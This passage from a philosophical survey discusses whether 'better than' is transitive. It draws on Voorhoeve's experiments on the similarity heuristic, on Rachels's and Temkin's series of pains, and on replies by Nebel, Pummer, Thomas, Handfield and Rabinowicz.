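A utilitarian, who wants the largest total gain, would prefer B to A and any later option to an earlier one. So would anyone who gives priority to the worse off. But A and B look similar in the harm they prevent and different in the number of people they help, so someone using the heuristic will choose A. A and E differ greatly in both respects, so the heuristic doesn't determine a choice between them.

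The next table gives the percentage of subjects who favoured the better-off group (the option named in each row) at least two times out of three.

| | against B | against C | against D | against E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58.2 | 41.8 | 31.6 | 22.8 |
| B | | 54.4 | 24.1 | 30.4 |
| C | | | 51.9 | 24.1 |
| D | | | | 38.0 |

Support for the better off was highest between neighbouring options and fell sharply when the options were further apart. D against E is an exception among the neighbouring pairs, perhaps because 15 and 12 people also look similar. Subjects also chose between treating ten people at 0.05 and fifty at 0.80. Treating the fifty would produce the larger total gain, 10.0 against 9.5, but 86 per cent chose the ten. Almost half of subjects (49.4 per cent) helped the better off in A against B and then the worse off in this choice, while 5.1 per cent did the reverse.

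Of the 79 subjects, 35.4 per cent had cycles that similarity can explain, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. Only 5.1 per cent had cycles that it cannot explain. The majority's choices formed the same A, B, C cycle, but this is weak evidence by itself, because majorities can cycle even when every voter has a transitive ranking.

Voorhoeve and colleagues argue that random slips would produce both kinds of individual cycle equally often. That holds only if slips are equally likely in every choice, and Birnbaum warns that unequal error rates can make transitive people look intransitive. Suppose someone prefers C to B and B to A, but finds neighbouring options so hard to compare that she picks at random between A and B and between B and C. Suppose she also errs one time in ten between A and C. She will produce the cycle that similarity predicts 22.5 per cent of the time (0.5 ×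 0.5 × 0.9) and the opposite one only 2.5 per cent of the time. The imbalance between the cycles is therefore weaker evidence for similarity-based choice than it looks. But guessing probably does not explain the whole result. About a third of the subjects helped the worse off almost every time, so 58.2 per cent of all subjects could have chosen A only if most of the others favoured it.

Voorhoeve and colleagues also matched each subject to the rule that best fitted their choices. The similarity heuristic was the best fit for 41.8 per cent of subjects, always helping the worse off for 35.4 per cent, always helping the greater number for 12.7 per cent, and maximizing total well-being for 5.1 per cent. The heuristic had an advantage because the researchers allowed subjects to differ somewhat in which options looked similar to them. When they assumed that every subject saw only neighbouring options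 as similar, its share fell to 36.7 per cent.

### Reasons and arithmetic

After the last round, subjects explained five of their choices in writing. When explaining their choice between A and B, 40.5 per cent appealed to the similar health gains. One wrote that "there was only 0.04 difference in severity of problem". For the choice between A and E, only 2.5 per cent gave this kind of reason, and 63.3 per cent mentioned the worse off. A second coder, who did not know the hypothesis, checked how the researchers had classified the answers. People may invent justifications afterwards, but these reasons changed from case to case as the heuristic predicts, and they are better evidence of how people chose than the cycles are.

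Several commentators suggested that many subjects were utilitarians who miscalculated the totals. This has some appeal, since few people can see at a glance that 27 × 0.09 is slightly more than 48 × 0.05. Voorhoeve and colleagues reply that when the totals were easier to work out, as with the ten and the fifty, most subjects gave up the larger total, knowingly or not, to help the worse off. Hardly anyone wrote about totals either. This is a good answer to the claim that the subjects were utilitarians, but it does not rule out that some subjects cared about the worse off and misjudged how much better B was. Some of them may have used the heuristic because the comparison was hard.

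### Limits of the health experiment

Nearly three quarters of the subjects were students, drawn from the pool of a highly selective university. The researchers think that people without such training may use the heuristic just as widely, but they did not test this.

The display also affected what looked similar. The gain per person is 80 per cent larger in B than in A, and the number of people is 78 per cent larger in A than in B, so the proportional differences are almost equal. But the screen showed the starting levels, 0.95 and 0.91, rather than the gains. Fewer people might have chosen A if it had shown the gains, 0.05 and 0.09. The screen also showed the well-being figures in much smaller type than the numbers of people. Voorhoeve and colleagues accept that the layout influenced the choices, though they point out that subjects gave well-being plenty of weight when the harms were clearly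 different.

The heuristic's result also depends on how people divide a case into dimensions. In a 1997 survey that Voorhoeve and colleagues discuss, most of the senior Canadian health professionals questioned would rather give 500 cancer patients twenty more years each than give 10,000 patients one more year each, though the total is 10,000 years either way. If the dimensions are the size of the benefit and the number of people, the options differ greatly on both and the heuristic gives no answer. If each patient's well-being is a separate dimension, the options look similar for each of the 10,000 and very different for each of the 500, so the heuristic favours the 500. Unless researchers find out separately which dimensions people use, they can fit the heuristic to a judgement after the fact.

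Voorhoeve and colleagues suggest that similarity also explains the usual judgements about the self-torturer and about Rachels's and Temkin's series of pains. Their subjects, however, divided benefits between groups of patients and never had to compare a short, severe pain with a longer, milder one in a single life. The health cases also had an independent standard, because B was better than A both in total and for the worse off, whereas Alice has no such standard for deciding whether $10,000 makes up for slightly more pain.

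## The dispute with Rachels and Temkin over pain and duration

There is also no independent standard that would show which judgement about Rachels's and Temkin's series of pains is mistaken. Voorhoeve and Binmore's first reply avoided this difficulty because it concerned the logic of the argument, not the judgements.

### Steps that never arrive

Rachels and Temkin hold that for any pain, a slightly milder pain that lasts much longer is worse. They infer that a series of such steps leads from torture to mild discomfort. In *Defending Transitivity against Zeno's Paradox*, Binmore and Voorhoeve object that this does not follow, because the steps might keep shrinking, like the stretches Achilles runs in Zeno's paradox. However many stretches he completes, another remains between him and the tortoise.

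Suppose torture has an intensity of 100 and mild discomfort an intensity of 10, and each step removes a tenth of the remaining gap. The intensities run 100, 91, 82.9, 75.6 and so on. After 50 steps the intensity is about 10.5, and no number of steps brings it down to 10. Under a transitive ranking, each longer, slightly milder pain in the series can then be worse than the one before, while mild discomfort of any length is still better than torture. In one such ranking, the badness of a pain above 10 is its duration multiplied by the amount its intensity exceeds 10, and all pains of 10 or less are better than any pain above 10. If each step doubles the duration, the badness grows by 80 per cent every time (0.9 × 2 = 1.8).

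Carlson considers this flaw merely technical. Rachels and Temkin's principle could mean that for every pain there is some small drop in intensity that extra duration can outweigh, where the size of the drop may depend on the pain. It could also mean that the same fixed drop works for every pain, which Carlson finds just as plausible. With a fixed drop of 5, the series gets from 100 to 10 in 18 steps. He adds that people can probably distinguish only a finite number of intensities, in which case the steps cannot keep shrinking forever. Temkin also does not need a general principle, since he finds it compelling that at least one suitable series exists.

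Carlson's repair works, and Voorhoeve's 2013 review does not rely on the Zeno objection. But the objection shows that the size of the steps matters. If the steps are tiny, the series needs many of them, and if each one multiplies the duration, the final pain may last longer than anyone can imagine.

### Too much weight on duration, then too little

In *Heuristics and Biases in a Purported Counter-Example* (2008), Voorhoeve offered a psychological explanation. Neighbouring pains in the series are similar in intensity, so people attend to duration. Voorhoeve's 2013 review cites studies showing that people often give too much weight to whichever dimension has their attention, so they may be too quick to judge the longer pain worse. Torture and mosquito bites differ in both dimensions, but the enormous difference in intensity gets most of people's attention. Duration then counts for less than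 it did between neighbouring pains, and this change in its weight can produce a cycle.

This diagnosis requires less than the one Voorhoeve and Binmore gave for the self-torturer. Alice had to ignore small differences in pain, whereas here people need only give them too little weight. This better matches how most people with cyclic preferences seemed to treat Tversky's gambles.

Voorhoeve also appeals to research on how people evaluate painful episodes, the best known of which is by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman et al. 1993) describes a study in which subjects saw series of discomfort ratings from 0 to 10, supposedly given every five minutes by someone having an unpleasant experience, such as hearing loud drilling. The subjects then judged how bad each episode was overall. A simple combination of the worst and final ratings accounted for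 94 per cent of the variance in their judgements. The length of the episode accounted for only another 3 per cent.

Kahneman found a similar pattern in patients who had colonoscopies lasting 4 to 69 minutes. According to Mind Hacks' *Why you might prefer more pain* (2013), patients' discomfort at its worst and near the end predicted how they felt about the procedure afterwards, but the length of the procedure did not.

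In another experiment, people put a hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds in one trial and 90 seconds in another, with the water warming slightly at the end of the longer trial. An online explainer, *The Duration Neglect Paradox*, reports that 69 per cent chose to repeat the longer trial. This was a mistake if they wanted to minimize their pain, because the longer trial included all the pain of the shorter one plus half a minute of milder discomfort.

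These studies are only loosely relevant to Rachels's and Temkin's cases. The patients and the cold-water subjects were judging from memory, and nobody had drawn their attention to duration, whereas Rachels and Temkin state the durations. People also take more account of duration when they see the course of an episode on a graph. Voorhoeve says that duration gets little weight in cases that do not direct attention to it. He therefore has to assume that a huge difference in intensity can distract people from a duration they have just read. This is plausible, but these experiments did not test it.

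The two kinds of research also cast doubt on different judgements. People who neglect duration may underestimate how bad a very long, mild pain is, and so be wrong to prefer it to torture. If they instead neglect small differences in intensity, their mistake may be in how they compare some pair of neighbouring pains in the spectrum.

### Temkin's reply

Temkin replied in *Rethinking the Good* that anyone who accepts Voorhoeve's diagnosis must reject a judgement about some pair of adjacent alternatives in the spectrum, which he found deeply implausible. He asked whether Voorhoeve, if he really faced the choice, would take a pain of −596 for four years over a pain of −597 for two.

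Voorhoeve replies that a series with such small steps would take far too long. If each step reduces the pain by one unit and doubles its duration, six steps lengthen it from two years to 128. After 33 steps, the pain lasts longer than the age of the universe, and its intensity is still −564. Getting from −597 to almost nothing in six steps would require a reduction of about 100 units per step. The first choice would then be between −597 for two years and roughly −500 for four, and the two years are no longer obviously better.

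Voorhoeve insists on something like an ordinary lifespan, citing David Lewis's view that a person survives only as long as memories, beliefs, values and aims connect the stages of a life closely enough. Someone who changed at the normal human rate for a thousand years might not remain the same person, so it is unclear whether she could care about the whole period out of self-interest.

Temkin suggests that a few small steps might be enough to get from torture to a mosquito bite. Seven steps of two inches take us from a very short man of 5 feet 2 inches to a very tall one of 6 feet 4 inches. If seven small steps also led from torture to a mosquito bite, a year of torture could turn into 128 years of mosquito-bite discomfort. Voorhoeve points out that Temkin gives no reason to think that pain is like height in this respect.

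Starting with a shorter period of torture would leave room for more steps. Five minutes doubled 23 times is about 80 years, so each step would need to remove only about 26 units. But it is less obvious that a lifetime of mild pain is better than five minutes of torture. Rachels's migraine series also avoids vast durations, because it fits into a day. Voorhoeve has to rely on the psychology to answer that series.

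Voorhoeve claims only that there is reason to suspect at least one of the judgements about neighbouring pains or the judgement about the first and last pains. He does not say which is wrong, or even that a judgement influenced by similarity must be wrong. His claim is enough to weaken the series as evidence against transitivity. But anyone who keeps transitivity still has to give up one of these judgements, and the psychology does not show which one.

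In *Reply to Horta* (2014), Temkin explains the cycle much as Voorhoeve does, but he does not treat the change in weight as a bias. When two pains are close in intensity, he says, people use a principle on which extra duration can outweigh a slight drop in intensity. When the pains are far apart, they use another principle, on which no amount of mild discomfort adds up to something as bad as torture. He argues that these principles do not contradict each other because neither applies to the comparisons that the other covers. On this view, which he calls essentially comparative, the factors that determine how good an outcome is can vary with the alternative it is compared with. Handfield argues in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity* that, on its most plausible interpretations, this view makes intransitivity possible but does not establish it.

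Temkin accepts that people can misjudge value by considering only some features of the options. In *Reply to Persson* (2014), he imagines outcomes X, Y and Z, where X and Y share one good feature, Y and Z share another, and X and Z share none. Someone who focuses on the shared features may judge X equal to Y and Y equal to Z, but not X equal to Z. Temkin calls this a "normative optical illusion" unless there is a good reason to ignore the differing features.

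Voorhoeve could similarly ask Temkin why duration should matter so much between neighbours in the pain series and so little between the extremes. In reply to the comparison with a sorites, Temkin says that the steps in his series are clearly perceptible and that people rank the neighbours firmly. But people can perceive a difference and still give it too little weight. Temkin needs to give a reason rather than rely on people's judgements alone, because Voorhoeve's objection is that those judgements are unreliable.

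### Many people instead of one

Temkin also describes series that involve many people. The first option cures one young person of a terminal illness. The next cures more people of something slightly less harmful, such as quadriplegia, and so on until the last option cures a vast number of people of a headache. Each option seems better than the one before it, yet saving the young person seems better than curing the headaches.

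Voorhoeve doubts Temkin's claim that these judgements belong to common-sense morality. The only relevant study he knows of found that a minority of respondents accepted the combination of views behind them. But many philosophers share the judgements, and Voorhoeve does not attribute them to the similarity heuristic. He offers a principle, Aggregate Relevant Claims, that could justify them.

On this principle, everyone who could benefit has a claim to be helped. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain and the worse off she would otherwise be. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. The right choice satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by strength.

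Suppose the options are to save one person from death, 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, or several billion from a very slight one. Suppose also that the 10,000 outweigh the one and the billions outweigh the 10,000, but that a claim to avoid a very slight impairment is irrelevant when someone's life is at stake. This looks like a cycle. Voorhoeve removes it by including the relevance of the claims in the description of each option, which gives this ranking from best to worst:

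1. curing the billions when their claims are relevant
2. curing the 10,000
3. saving the one
4. curing the billions when their claims are irrelevant

The billions appear twice in the ranking because curing them when nobody is dying is a different option from curing them when somebody is dying. The ranking is transitive, and if all three groups need help, the 10,000 come first.

Temkin objects that this gives up the main practical benefit of transitivity, which is that people can find the best option by comparing fixed alternatives two at a time. Voorhoeve replies that the loss is only an inconvenience, because once people know which options are available, they know which claims are relevant and can compare the options in pairs as usual.

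Any cycle could be removed by describing the options finely enough, so there must be a reason for treating two options as different. Voorhoeve's reason is that each person has a separate claim, and respect for separate persons limits how far one may depart from the strongest individual claim for the sake of a larger total. The philosopher Frances Kamm takes the related view that curing the billions would be disrespectful to the person who is dying. On her interpretation, people may be right to save the one even if curing the billions would produce a better outcome, so their choices do not show that "better than" is cyclic. Neither reason applies to the pain series, where a single person has all the pains and nobody else has a competing claim.

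The experiment on health care priorities is a problem for this defence. Neighbouring options in the many-person series involve similarly severe harms but different numbers of people, and Voorhoeve and colleagues later called people's judgements untrustworthy under these conditions. The principle does not support the judgements they criticized, because it favours the worse-off group when that group's total gain is also larger. But if judgements about such pairs are unreliable, they cannot support the principle much, and it then has to rest on the argument about separate persons.

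### Defences without psychology

Nebel (2017), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, argues against the intransitivists without questioning how people form their judgements. He combines pleasures and pains in a single series of lives:

| Life | Pleasure | Pain |
|---|---|---|
| A | about 101 million years, mild | 1 year of agony |
| B | about 50 million years, slightly more intense | 2 years, slightly milder than A's |
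| … | … | … |
| Y | 6 years, very intense | about 17 million years, very mild |
| Z | 3 years of ecstasy | about 34 million years, even milder |

Each life has half as much time in pleasure and twice as much in pain as the one before, with only slight changes in intensity. Rachels and Temkin's reasoning about neighbouring lives implies that each life is worse than the one before. But their reasoning about extremes implies that A is a bad life, because no amount of mild pleasure makes up for a year of agony, and that Z is a good one.

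Nebel then adds what he calls the badness principle, that anything worse than something bad is also bad. Since A is bad and B is worse, B is bad. The same reasoning applies to C and every later life, so Z must be bad, although it was supposed to be good. An intransitivist who accepts the judgements about neighbours and extremes must therefore reject the badness principle or deny that any of these lives is good or bad.

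Temkin offers a possible counterexample to principles of this kind, in which a head gains many hairs at each step while a bald spot slowly spreads. The head might get hairier every time and still end up bald. Nebel finds this incredible, because if a slightly larger bald spot can make a head bald however much hair it gains elsewhere, he sees no reason why the extra hair should still make it hairier. He also argues that nobody could want x, prefer y to x, and yet not want y.

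Nebel concedes that his arguments for the badness principle are not decisive. If "bad" means worse than a neutral life, the principle is just transitivity applied to comparisons with a neutral life, so someone who already doubts transitivity may doubt the principle too. But intransitivists who reject it can no longer say that, even if some options form a cycle, people should at least choose good ones over bad ones, because a good life could then be worse than a bad one.

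Pummer (2017), in *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*, keeps the original series of pains but compares each with the same two years of torture. Three years of torture is worse than two, so some much longer period of slightly milder pain should also be worse than the two years of torture, because a slight drop in intensity cannot cancel out an unlimited increase in duration. Repeating this step leads to the conclusion that some number of years with a hangnail is worse than two years of torture. This argument does not use transitivity, since every comparison is with the same two years.

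An intransitivist can block this argument by saying that at some point, a slight drop in intensity makes the pain no longer worse than the torture, however long the pain lasts. Pummer calls this hypersensitivity to intensity. But people accept Rachels and Temkin's judgements about neighbouring pains because they think enough extra duration can always outweigh a slight drop in intensity. It would be odd to think this when comparing two neighbouring pains directly but deny it when comparing each of them with torture.

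Temkin's essentially comparative view could allow for this difference, since on that view duration may matter less in a comparison with torture. Pummer replies that the requirement to treat the two kinds of comparison alike is still plausible in its own right, just as Temkin still finds transitivity plausible. Pummer concludes that the pain series provides at most a weak reason to reject transitivity, but does not say which of the other claims is false.

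### Vagueness and incommensurability

Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, explains why no single step looks false. Suppose one pleasure "outdoes" another if it is ecstatic for at least as long and has a greater total intensity over time. This relation is transitive. If we start with an ecstatic pleasure and repeatedly make it slightly less intense and twice as long, each new pleasure seems to outdo the last. But the first pleasure to fall below ecstasy is not ecstatic for any time, so it cannot outdo the one before it. Because "ecstatic" is vague, nobody can say which step this is.

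Thomas suggests that "better than" may be vague in a similar way, so that each step in a series is true or nearly true but the small errors add up. Rachels objects that a step in a sorites makes no difference, whereas each of his steps does. The example also answers this objection, because the steps in Thomas's series make a difference and vagueness is still the right diagnosis. Thomas does not claim that it is the right diagnosis for every such series.

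Other philosophers hold that some neighbours are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) apply this idea to a series of populations, some of which they think are only "almost better" than the ones before. That relation, unlike "better than", is not transitive. Nebel thinks that incommensurability cannot explain his series of mixed lives. If A is bad and B is not, then B is presumably better than A. So if A is bad, and B is worse than A or incommensurable with it, B must also be bad. Repeating this reasoning along the series implies that Z is bad too.

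Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018), in *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments*, accept that both approaches can save transitivity but argue that they have a significant drawback. Suppose that no amount of mild pain is worse than a year of agony. If "better than" is transitive, the series must contain a pain that no slightly milder pain can be worse than, however long the milder pain lasts. If the two pains are incommensurable, they must stay so even when the milder one lasts a billion times longer. Handfield and Rabinowicz call this radical incommensurability. It is hard to accept because in more familiar cases, making one option much worse eventually settles the comparison. Vagueness can explain why nobody can find the point where extra duration stops being enough, but there must still be such a point, unless enough mild pain is worse than a year of agony.
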